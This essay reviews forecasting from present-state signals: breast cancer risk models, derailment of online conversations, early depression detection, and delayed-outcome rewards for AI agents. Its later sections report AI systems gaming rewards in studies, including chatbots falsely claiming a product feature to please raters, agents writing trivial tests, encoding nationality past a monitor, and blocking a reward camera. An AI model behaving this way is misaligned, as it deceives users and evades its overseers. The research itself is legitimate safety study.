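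A radiologist's review confirmed that Mirai also uses benign calcifications. Women with benign breast disease have a higher risk of cancer later, so a feature that a model learned by detecting lesions can also help to forecast cancer in a woman who doesn't have it yet. AuntMinnie's *AI model uses diverse data to predict breast cancer* reports that another team that tested Mirai suggested precancerous changes may be an important reason for its performance.

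Newer models may use the same kind of signal. The model in *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) outperformed Mirai and AsymMirai at every horizon from one to five years. In the paper's example images, the areas that contributed most to the score were mainly in the breast that later developed cancer, and they contributed more as the lesion grew.

### When a detector is good enough

A simple model of progression explains much of this. Suppose a scan gives each person an index z, from 0 for healthy to 1 for severe disease, and doctors make the diagnosis at 0.8. A person whose index rises by v each year will have a diagnosis within H years if:

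z + v × H ≥ 0.8

In a slow disease, v might range from 0 to 0.1. Over one year, only people who start with an index of at least 0.7 can reach 0.8, so a detector that measures z accurately can rule out everyone else. Over ten years, even a person who starts at 0 can reach 0.8, and the outcome depends much more on v. In a fast disease, where v can be as high as 0.8, the same is true after one year.

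So borrowing a detector works best for slow diseases and short horizons. Early signs must also resemble late ones, or a detector trained on established disease won't measure z in people at an early stage. The resemblance is fairly good for shrinkage of the hippocampus and for breast tumours that grow slowly enough to be visible years before diagnosis, but apparently not for grade 3 cancers. These are special cases of the earlier condition that the traits that reveal a present state should also predict the later outcome.

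The MCI results show that a detector needs a new cut-off to predict later disease. A developer can set one with even a modest number of later outcomes, and can also combine the detector's score with information about people who show no signs yet, as Transpara Risk does with breast texture.

Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues suggest that risk models influenced by visible lesions may favour cancers that stay detectable for a long time before causing symptoms. The next routine screen might find many of these cancers anyway. Extra scans could do more for women with aggressive cancers, so the researchers want future studies to test whether risk models can identify these women.

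## Forecasting when conversations turn hostile

A detector can forecast breast cancer partly because a small tumour may already be visible on the scan, but an argument heading for a personal attack may show no such definite sign. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) gives the example of two Wikipedia editors who disagree about whether Belgium had one long political crisis or two shorter ones. One editor keeps asking for sources and the other keeps replying dismissively. No single comment is openly offensive, but the discussion ends in a personal attack.

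A moderator who wants to step in early needs a forecast of such an attack, which judging whether each comment is rude does not provide. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, measured how much harder it is to forecast an attack than to detect one. They trained BART, a small language model, on Wikipedia discussions, half of which ended in an attack. When BART could read whole discussions, it was 95.5% accurate at recognising which ones contained an attack. When they hid the last comment and trained BART to predict the outcome, accuracy fell to 65.4%.

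### The Conversations Gone Awry task

Most research on this problem uses a task called Conversations Gone Awry. A model reads a conversation one comment at a time and, after each, either raises an alert or waits for the next. It should raise an alert before a personal attack occurs, and raise none if the conversation stays civil. Researchers call a conversation that ends in an attack "derailed".

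The smaller of the task's two datasets contains 4,188 discussions between Wikipedia editors. Its creators used an automatic toxicity score from 0 to 1 to find discussions in which the last comment scored above 0.6 and every earlier one below 0.4. Crowdworkers then checked that each discussion had started civilly and that one user had attacked another.

The larger dataset comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Moderators remove comments that break the rule "Don't be rude or hostile to other users", and a conversation counts as derailed if it ends with such a removal. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) report expanding the dataset from 6,842 conversations to 19,578, but Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) give its size as 20,576 in *Wait! There's a Way Out*.

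Nobody checked that the earlier comments in the Reddit conversations were civil. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, ran a toxicity detector on the earlier version of the Reddit data and found toxic language before the last comment in 31.9% of conversations, compared with 0.1% in the Wikipedia data. A model can therefore get some Reddit conversations right by detecting rudeness that is already there. But the stricter Wikipedia filter excludes discussions that become heated and then recover, which is why Kim and colleagues work mainly with the Reddit data.

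Both datasets pair every derailed conversation with a civil one of similar length from the same Wikipedia talk page or Reddit post. This prevents a model from succeeding just by learning that politics is a heated topic. It also means half of the conversations in the data derail, far more than on a real forum.

An alert at any point before the attack counts as a hit, and an alert at any point in a civil conversation counts as a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with each new comment. If a model had an independent 10% chance of raising a false alarm after each comment, it would wrongly flag 41% of five-comment civil conversations (1 − 0.9⁵).

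Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's model, CRAFT, was the first to forecast this way. They trained it to write the next reply in a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations, then trained it further on the labelled ones. It caught 77% of attacks in the Wikipedia data but raised false alarms in 44% of civil discussions. Its correct warnings came an average of three comments before the attack, and more than half came at least three hours before.

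### Training on the last moment before an attack

CRAFT and most later models share a training flaw. For a conversation of N comments, developers give the model comments 1 to N − 1 and train it to predict whether comment N is an attack, so each conversation supplies one training example. In use, the model has to make a forecast after each comment. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard point out that the model learns to predict whether the next comment will be an attack, while its users want to know whether any later comment will be.

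Because this method counts back from the attack, every derailed conversation in the training data ends one comment before it, when tempers are usually at their worst. Kim and colleagues argue that this biases models towards detecting immediate tension. Such a model has little chance to learn what a conversation looks like four comments before an attack, or how a tense one calms down.

The obvious remedy is to train on every prefix, so that a conversation of N comments supplies N − 1 examples. Each prefix gets the whole conversation's label, which is correct because the model is predicting whether an attack comes later. But models trained this way have been less accurate. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard tested this with the language model BERT. Altarawneh, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Conversation Derailment Forecasting with Graph Convolutional Networks*, using a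 graph model that also represents who replied to whom. Lead times are measured in comments.

| Model and data | Accuracy, whole conversations | Accuracy, prefixes | Lead time, whole conversations | Lead time, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia | 64.7% | 64.3% | 2.60 | 2.85 |
| BERT, Reddit | 62.0% | 56.5% | 3.90 | 4.06 |
| Graph model, Wikipedia | 66.4% | 65.7% | 2.73 | 2.96 |
| Graph model, Reddit | 62.9% | 62.1% | 4.03 | 4.12 |

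*Knowledge-Aware Conversation Derailment Forecasting Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2024) reports the same pattern for a model with added common-sense knowledge.

One likely reason is that many attacks have no early signs. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard got their best results by using only prefixes that ended within the last few comments, and by giving partial conversations a third of the weight of full ones. Including earlier prefixes produced many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since BART's accuracy was only 55.6% when given just the first two comments of a Wikipedia discussion. If an early prefix looks the same whether or not an attack follows, labelling it "derailed" mostly trains the model to flag ordinary conversations.

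Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard attribute the large drop on Reddit to noisy data, because one conversation that is already toxic produces several misleading examples. Noise can't be the whole explanation, as the graph model lost less than one point on the same data.

The scoring also favours the standard method because an alert one comment before an attack earns as much credit as an alert five comments before. A model that detects only immediate tension therefore loses little. On Wikipedia, training on prefixes reduced the share of BERT's correct forecasts that came at the last possible comment from 17.5% under standard training to 7.5%. A moderator who needs time to act might well accept losing 0.4 points of accuracy for earlier alerts.

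### Generating possible continuations

Zhang and colleagues tried to forecast derailment by having a model write what might come next in a conversation. They first trained Mistral 7B, an open language model, on the conversation transcripts, because language models rarely write insults without such training. The model then wrote five continuations of each test conversation. A separate classifier judged whether each extended conversation had derailed, and the majority judgment became the forecast.

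On Wikipedia discussions, this raised accuracy from 64.5% to 71.4% with a Mistral classifier and from 65.4% to 69.2% with BART. In a small set of four-comment Reddit exchanges, the Mistral classifier improved from 90.4% to 93.1%. That set is easier because its civil examples end with a comment that changed someone's mind, so the model has to distinguish hostility from successful persuasion.

Most of these gains depend on forecasting just before the final comment, and a real moderator could not know in advance which comment would be last. When the system saw only the first two or four comments, generating continuations changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.8 points. Kim and colleagues later tested a similar method on Reddit, forecasting after every comment, and it was slightly less accurate than the same model without simulations.

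### Forecasts that recover

Standard scores ignore a model's predictions after its first alert. Tran and colleagues compared 13 models on the same data and added a measure of whether forecasts recover. A recovery happens when a model raises an alert but no longer predicts an attack by the last comment it processes. The recovery is correct if the conversation stays civil and incorrect if an attack follows.

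Recovery = (correct recoveries − incorrect recoveries) / number of test conversations

Gemma2 9B, an open model from Google, was the most accurate on the Reddit data, at 71.0%. It made correct recoveries in 8.4% of its test conversations and incorrect ones in 6.6%, for a score of +1.8. Mistral 7B was almost as accurate and scored +2.9, so Tran and colleagues suggest that it may be better for tools that show people a live forecast. CRAFT had the highest score, +4.9, but the lowest accuracy, 62.8%.

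CRAFT's score is high partly because it had more mistakes to correct. It raised false alarms in 55.5% of civil conversations, about 28% of the whole test set, and recovered from 43% of those false alarms. Gemma2 raised far fewer and recovered from 49%. Both models also dropped about 17% of their correct alerts. Measuring recoveries per alert, as here, gives a fairer comparison than measuring them per conversation.

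Gemma2 withdrew about half of its false alarms after reading more of the conversation, but it also withdrew a smaller share of its correct ones. A system that sometimes waited before raising an alert might avoid some of those false alarms.

### How people decide when to raise an alert

Kim and colleagues turned the task into a game to study how people handle this decision. Nine volunteers each played two scored rounds of ten Reddit conversations. After every comment, they either raised an alert or revealed the next comment, and at the end of each conversation they learned whether they had been right. Half of the conversations ended in an attack. The game used 84 different conversations, and nobody read the same one twice.

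In the second round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 15.6% of civil conversations, down from 24.4% in the first. Gemma2's rate on the same conversations was 36.2%. The volunteers also caught fewer attacks than Gemma2, only 55.6%, so their accuracy was similar to the model's, at about 70%. The sample is small, with 7 false alarms in 45 readings. If the readings are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the volunteers' false alarm rate runs from about 8% to 29%, still below Gemma2's 36.2%.

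Kim and colleagues reject the possibility that the volunteers demanded stronger evidence before acting, because Gemma2's estimated probability of an attack averaged 0.61 when people raised an alert and 0.72 when the model did. But the model raises an alert only when its estimate exceeds a fixed threshold, while people could raise one at any estimate, so the model's average was bound to be high.

Kim and colleagues argue that people choose to wait when they expect tension to pass. They used the model's estimate as a measure of tension and found that this estimate fell after 61% of the model's alerts but only 24% of the human ones. Part of this gap may be a statistical artefact, because the model raises an alert when its own estimate is unusually high, and such estimates tend to be followed by lower ones.

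A better comparison uses only moments when the model raised a false alarm. Tension fell after 71.6% of these false alarms overall, and after 78.6% of those where the volunteers had chosen to wait. This supports the idea that people can anticipate a recovery, but the difference is much smaller than the one between 61% and 24%.

### Waiting when a conversation may recover

Kim and colleagues then built a similar kind of patience into the model. After each comment, their system works as follows:

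1. Gemma2 estimates the probability that the conversation will derail. If the estimate is below the threshold, the system waits for the next comment.
2. If the estimate is above the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next replies.
3. Gemma2 makes a new estimate for each of the ten extended conversations, and the system counts how many fall back below the threshold.
4. If at least eight do, the system waits for the real next comment and starts again. Otherwise it raises an alert.

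The table shows results on the full Reddit test set. Random deferral waits at random about as often as the full system does. The researchers used the test data to choose the stricter threshold, so that its false-alarm rate would match that of selective deferral.

| Method | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 alone | 70.9% | 34.3% | 76.1% |
| With selective deferral | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% |
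| With random deferral | 69.4% | 30.2% | 69.0% |
| With a stricter threshold | 70.0% | 26.7% | 66.8% |

Deferral cut the false-alarm rate by 7.6 points, but also cut the share of attacks caught by 7.7 points. Most of this change comes from raising fewer alerts, which a stricter threshold would also achieve. At the same false-alarm rate, deferral catches 68.4% of attacks and a stricter threshold catches 66.8%. That gain is modest, but the threshold was chosen using the test answers, which a real system would not have.

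The trade-off looks better when attacks are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations on a forum would end in an attack, and the error rates stay the same. Gemma2 alone would catch 38 attacks and raise 326 false alarms. With deferral, it would catch 34 and raise 254, so moderators would avoid 72 false alarms but miss four more attacks. Almost nine in ten alerts would still be false. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledged in 2019 that balanced data was a practical limitation and that rare attacks would call for a stricter threshold.

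### Early detection of depression

Some systems attach the label to a person instead of a conversation. In eRisk, a series of research competitions running since 2017, teams process Reddit users' posts in chronological order and try to identify people with depression as early as possible. "Early" here means after reading few posts. A person may have been ill long before the first of them, so the task is not necessarily forecasting.

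The reason is how researchers found the users. Losada and Crestani (2016), in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, searched Reddit for phrases like "I was diagnosed with depression" and read the matches to confirm they were genuine. They found 137 such users and compared them with 755 others, some of whom discussed depression because a relative had it. They removed the post that mentioned the diagnosis and kept the rest of each user's history. Some users had been diagnosed the week they wrote that post, so most of their history came before the diagnosis, but others had been diagnosed years earlier and wrote most of their posts afterwards.

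*RSDD-Time* (MacAvaney, Desmet and colleagues, 2018) examined 598 posts from another Reddit collection built on the same kind of statement. The diagnosis was from the previous two months in only 27 posts and more than three years old in 97, while 408 gave no usable date. In 225 posts, readers could not tell whether the person was still depressed. Such a label is less informative than a snapshot because it doesn't show when it was true.

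The competition has since become more realistic in other ways. Teams now see whole discussion threads, including other people's comments, and cannot withdraw an alert once they have raised it (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*). The 2025 test set had 102 users with depression and 807 without. The threads of those with depression covered more than four and a half years on average, so an alert near the start of the record could come long before an episode of depression, during one or after it.

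eRisk scores timing with a measure called early risk detection error (ERDE), which Losada and Crestani introduced. Each user adds a cost, and the score is the average cost, so lower is better:

- A user without depression costs 0 if there is no alert and c if there is one.
- A user with depression costs 1 if there is no alert.
- A user with depression who gets an alert after k posts costs 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − o)), where o is a chosen deadline, often 50.

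*A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives c in the first competition as 52/401 (about 0.13), the share of test users who had depression.

Suppose there are ten users, two of them with depression, and the deadline is 50 posts. A system correctly flags one of the two after 8 posts and the other after 60, and it raises one false alarm. The penalties are almost 0, almost 1 and 0.13, so the ERDE is 1.13/10, or 0.113. If the later alert had come after 40 posts, the ERDE would have been 0.013. An alert after 40 posts gets practically the same penalty as one after 8, because nearly all of the increase happens between posts 45 and 55.

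A system that raised an alert for all ten users after one post would score 0.104, slightly better than the system with the late alert, despite eight false alarms. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, reports that one alert rule trained by reinforcement learning ended up flagging everyone.

*An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (2022) explains that eRisk also reports a latency-weighted F1, partly because of ERDE's limitations. F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of cases found. The weighted version lowers F1 more when the median number of posts read before a correct alert is higher. Neither ERDE nor latency-weighted F1 uses the date when a person became ill.

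In 2026, the highest F1 was 0.83, from a team that read a median of nine threads before a correct alert. Another team scored 0.75 with a median of two. Chiu's main system scored 0.72 with a median of eight, out of a possible 500. Like the deferral mechanism for conversations, it separates the estimate from the decision. One model estimates the probability of depression, and a second decides when to raise an alert. The second model can do so only after three confident rounds in a row.

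That rule did not prevent a persistent error in development tests, where nine users without a depression label received very high scores after a few threads. Chiu found that these users wrote sympathetically about depression, referring to other people's experiences or their own past episodes. Some of these alerts may be due to the labels as well as the model, since a person with past episodes is not a clear negative case. Adding other people's comments to the model's input raised precision from 0.71 to 0.80 on the official test, perhaps by showing when a user was offering support.

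A true forecasting task would need a date of onset for each person and would use only posts from before that date. The controls would have to be people who were well at the same point and stayed well. Given the missing dates that MacAvaney and colleagues found, self-reported diagnoses alone would probably provide few such cases.

### Acting before anyone has broken a rule

A moderator who locks a discussion because a model predicts an attack stops people from speaking before anyone has broken a rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that misuse of their method could amount to censorship. Kim and colleagues warn that needless interventions may disrupt legitimate disagreement or suppress minority views.

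More accurate forecasts would not fully answer this objection. Among conversations with a well-calibrated 70% chance of an attack, 30 in 100 would stay civil if left alone, and in the other 70 nobody has attacked anyone yet. The forecast is also for the whole conversation, so locking the conversation silences the person who would have been attacked along with the attacker. Because the Reddit labels record what moderators removed, a model may also learn to predict attacks by people whom moderators treat more strictly.

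A forecast doesn't have to lead to a penalty. Tran and colleagues describe ConvoWizard, a tool that shows people how likely their online discussion is to derail and whether the reply they are drafting would raise or lower the tension. They can then change the reply or post it anyway. Moderators can also use forecasts to choose which discussions to watch, and act only if somebody breaks a rule.

How certain a forecast needs to be depends on the action it would trigger, so one threshold can't suit both a private warning and a locked discussion. Let B be the benefit of intervening when an attack would have occurred, and C the harm of intervening when it would not. Intervening is worthwhile on average only if the probability of an attack exceeds C/(B + C). Using invented values, the threshold is 20% for a private warning with B = 4 and C = 1, and 80% for a locked discussion with B = 4 and C =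 16.

Warnings still have drawbacks. Kim and colleagues cite a user study in which 62% of participants reported false alarms as a common problem. People may also find it intrusive to be told that their argument is about to turn nasty. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard say that platforms should consider how to tell users about the forecasting, both in advance and when it affects them.

Even an offer of help to someone who may be depressed reveals that somebody has analysed their posts for signs of illness. Losada and Crestani say that such systems can never replace trained medical practitioners and that a legal framework should govern their use. The case for acting on a forecast is therefore strongest when the people being monitored have agreed to it and can ignore the warning. Moderators should not delete comments, lock discussions or ban users until somebody has broken a rule.

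## Rewarding agents for results that come after the episode

The rewards that train AI agents can also come too early. Even an outcome reward, which covers a whole episode, is a snapshot of how things stand at the end. At that point, a customer may be satisfied with a chatbot's advice, or a program may pass its tests. Whether the user got what they wanted may become clear only later, when the customer's new television arrives or another developer has to change the code.

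### Satisfaction before and after a purchase

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this can go wrong when the chatbot gives advice. The value of advice depends on what happens after the user acts on it, so a rater who gives feedback at the end of the conversation has to guess, relying on what the chatbot has just told them.

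Let s stand for the facts, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution, and z for the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the total benefit the customer can expect later if the facts are s and they act on z. Liang and colleagues compare two ways to value the conversation:

Foresight value = sum over all s of b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

Hindsight value = sum over all s of P(s) × EU(s, z)

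Here b(s | z) is how likely the customer thinks each s is, while P(s) comes from a world model, a program that simulates what would happen. Good advice can raise both values by leading the customer to a better choice, which changes EU. But the assistant can also raise the foresight value by making the customer too optimistic, which changes b. The assistant can't change P if the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

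In an invented example, a customer needs an 8K television, and one listing doesn't give the resolution. The world model estimates a 10% chance that the television has 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| What the assistant says | Customer's belief in 8K | Customer's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listing doesn't give the resolution | 10% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
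| The television has 8K | 95% | Buys it | 0.90 | −0.80 |

Feedback based on foresight rewards the false claim, while feedback based on hindsight rewards the honest answer. This can work even if the world model is inaccurate. If the model estimated the chance at 30%, the false claim would still score −0.40, but at 60% the claim would score +0.20 and beat the honest answer. Keeping the simulation independent stops the assistant from using persuasion to raise its score, but it doesn't correct the simulation's errors.

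### The shopping experiment

The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), lets a customer make a choice, simulates the result, and shows it to the rater before asking for feedback. Liang and colleagues tested it mainly in a simulated online shop. Each customer had a firm requirement and a choice of three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full listing, but the customer had to ask about the features. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and the rater, and also served as the world model. Two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, played the chatbot and learned from 10,000 pairwise comparisons of conversations.

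The experiment measured each customer's utility as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any product that met the requirement, divided by the price the customer paid

In one conversation, the customer needed an 8K television. Two televisions had 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one would score 1, and buying the more expensive one would score 0.77. A third television cost $1,010, but the listing didn't include its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that the $1,010 television had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

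As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell below zero. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. Hindsight here is partial, meaning customers learned only about the product they had bought.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
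| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement and would have been better off buying nothing. The training improved the surrogate but worsened the outcome, like the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but raised deaths. Hindsight raised utility to 0.18, which is still low when an ideal purchase scores 1. The last row supports the claim that a weaker world model can be enough.

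Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained with hindsight. Participants chose which questions to ask and received answers the chatbot had written in advance. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could keep it or return it. Finally, everyone gave a second rating.

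| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at first ratings would see almost no difference between the chatbots. First ratings correlated significantly with utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the other.

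The evidence comes from simple tasks, though, with only three products and a single fact that determined whether a purchase was good, which the customer learned immediately. The simulation didn't have to predict later outcomes, such as the television breaking after two years or the customer wishing they had bought a smaller one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with several stages. Their theory also requires a long enough horizon, because its bound on the error from stopping the simulation early shrinks as the simulation covers more steps.

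Hindsight can also be incomplete. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. With partial hindsight, the customer would learn that the dishwasher had adjustable racks, but not that a cheaper one did too. Liang and colleagues warn that partial hindsight may encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. The rating comes later than in RLHF, but it is still a snapshot of what the customer knows at that point.

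### Tests and maintainers

The usual outcome reward for a coding agent depends on whether its final code passes a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, applies the same standard to 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

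Maintainers' decisions are noisy. They would have accepted only 68% of a sample of human fixes that the projects had adopted, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. The tests were much more reliable when they rejected a fix. In a small check of 27 problems, they had rejected a valid fix for only one.

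Human developers normally revise their work after a review, but the models had no chance to, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR therefore doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable code. A maintainer's decision is also a forecast, based on experience of what causes trouble later, but nobody in the study waited to see which fixes caused trouble.

### Following code through later changes

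Several benchmarks from 2026 follow code through later changes. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise "snapshot-style" benchmarks because a brittle fix and a clean one can pass the same tests, and the difference appears only when the program has to change. Their benchmark, *SWE-CI*, has 100 tasks, each with an old and a new version of a real project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. One agent examines the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent changes the code to meet them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

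The score is a weighted average of progress after each round, and later rounds can count for more. Suppose one agent's progress over three rounds is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another's is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, both score 0.5. If each round counts twice as much as the one before, the first agent scores 0.46 and the second 0.59.

In more than three-quarters of the tasks, most of the 20 models tested broke something that had previously worked. Only two models, both from the Claude Opus series, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. Newer models from the same company always scored higher than older ones, so the problem seems to be shrinking. The 233 days are how long human developers took, and the agents' code didn't have to keep working in use for that long.

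In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build programs from scratch and then extend them in stages. One program searches Python code at first and must later handle JavaScript, C++ and other languages. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the program will have to rewrite much of it. The best of 15 models passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at only 14.8% of stages. Complexity became more concentrated in already complicated functions in 77% of runs, and the share of redundant code rose in 75.5%. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the initial code but didn't slow its decline in quality.

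A program also gets harder to extend as it grows, so a low score at later stages doesn't prove that the agent's earlier code caused it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these explanations. They took sequences of three changes from 50 real projects and gave an agent each later task twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with its own. The agent never saw the tests.

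Across 1,996 such pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. When success also required every earlier test to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. In one project, an agent's first change split the input into lines incorrectly. The agent reused that logic in the next task and failed, though it solved the task when it started from the developers' code.

The gap depended on whether the inherited code passed the earlier tests. The last row below also leaves out tasks that the earlier changes had already solved and a few that the researchers couldn't check.

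| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

The 1.9% is low partly by definition, because an agent can't succeed without repairing the failures it inherits. The row for code that passes is more informative. It resembles Prentice's check for surrogates, which tests whether treatment still predicts the outcome among patients in the same state. Here the state is passing all earlier tests, and whether an agent or a developer wrote the code made no clear difference to success on the next task. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.5 points in the developers' favour to 6.1 points in the agent's.

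So passing tests can be a good enough label, at least for one or two further changes by another agent. The changes in this study were small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, and the damage that Orlanski and colleagues measured might take longer to matter. The result also depends on thorough tests that the agent can't see, because an agent rewarded for passing known tests may learn only to pass those tests.

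### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. They measured output in pull requests, or proposed changes to the code. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. That share should have risen if AI had been filling the software with obvious faults.

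A revert is a later outcome, but like a diagnosis, it depends on somebody noticing a problem. That person must then trace the fault to a particular change and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. With less human review, some faults may have gone unnoticed. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower harm because reverts miss many defects, failures in service and code that is hard to maintain.

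Another difficulty is that an agent rewarded for avoiding reverts could succeed by writing better code or by writing code whose faults are hard to trace.

### The case against training on outcomes

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worry about reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designers would not want. When a hack takes several steps, each step can look harmless, and an overseer may not understand the plan even after seeing all of it. Rewarding an agent for distant results gives it a reason to find such plans. Waiting longer for the outcome therefore gives the agent more opportunity to influence how the outcome looks.

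Their alternative is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step t to maximise the current reward r plus the later rewards, which a factor γ between 0 and 1 can discount:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA instead maximises:

rₜ + Aₜ

The approval, Aₜ, is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what follows. The training is short-sighted, or myopic, because later rewards don't affect the current action. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are worthwhile.

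In the first of three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI rater scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem well. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, and the code then scores 0.5 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary training without discounting favours trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.9, compared with 1.4 for thorough tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step with 0.9 in both cases, so it doesn't favour trivial tests.

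The real results followed this pattern. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and a high reward, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA produced a lower reward but better code. In this example, MONA gives the agent no incentive to prefer thorough tests either, so the agent's habits before training matter.

In the second experiment, an agent rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide nationality in its wording. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't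 catch this. The agent trained with MONA did about as well as it could without using nationality.

The third used a simple grid world in which an agent is meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. An agent trained over a long horizon blocked the camera and collected the reward twice, but one trained with MONA didn't.

### Hindsight and approval compared

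Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval based on outcomes. In the loan task, they replaced the rater's judgement with a simulated decision, made by a fixed copy of the model that read the rewritten application. The hidden signals returned because the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the fixed copy responded to it. They cite this as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback, and name Liang and colleagues' method as the kind of approach they want to avoid for future superhuman models.

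The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. The loan task deliberately used a flawed outcome, in which the "correct" decisions depended on nationality, whereas utility in the shop measured what the customer wanted. The shopping chatbot also had little opportunity for a long plan, because a single false claim was enough to hack its reward. MONA alone would not prevent that claim if the customer supplied the approval, because that approval would be the foresight value that Liang and colleagues criticise. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't solve one-step hacks and want other methods to deal with them.

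MONA also limits performance. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably not have rewarded it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring and correcting hacks would usually be enough. Agents have become far more capable since then, so that advice may no longer hold.

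The two groups disagree mainly about the overseer's foresight. Liang and colleagues assume that people forecast badly when an assistant controls their information, but can judge a result once they see it. Farquhar and colleagues assume that an overseer can recognise most useful steps in advance, but that a capable agent may find ways to make a bad result look good. They don't require the overseer's foresight to be perfect. In the grid world, even very noisy approval could produce good behaviour without hacking if the agent was trained to look a suitable number of steps ahead.

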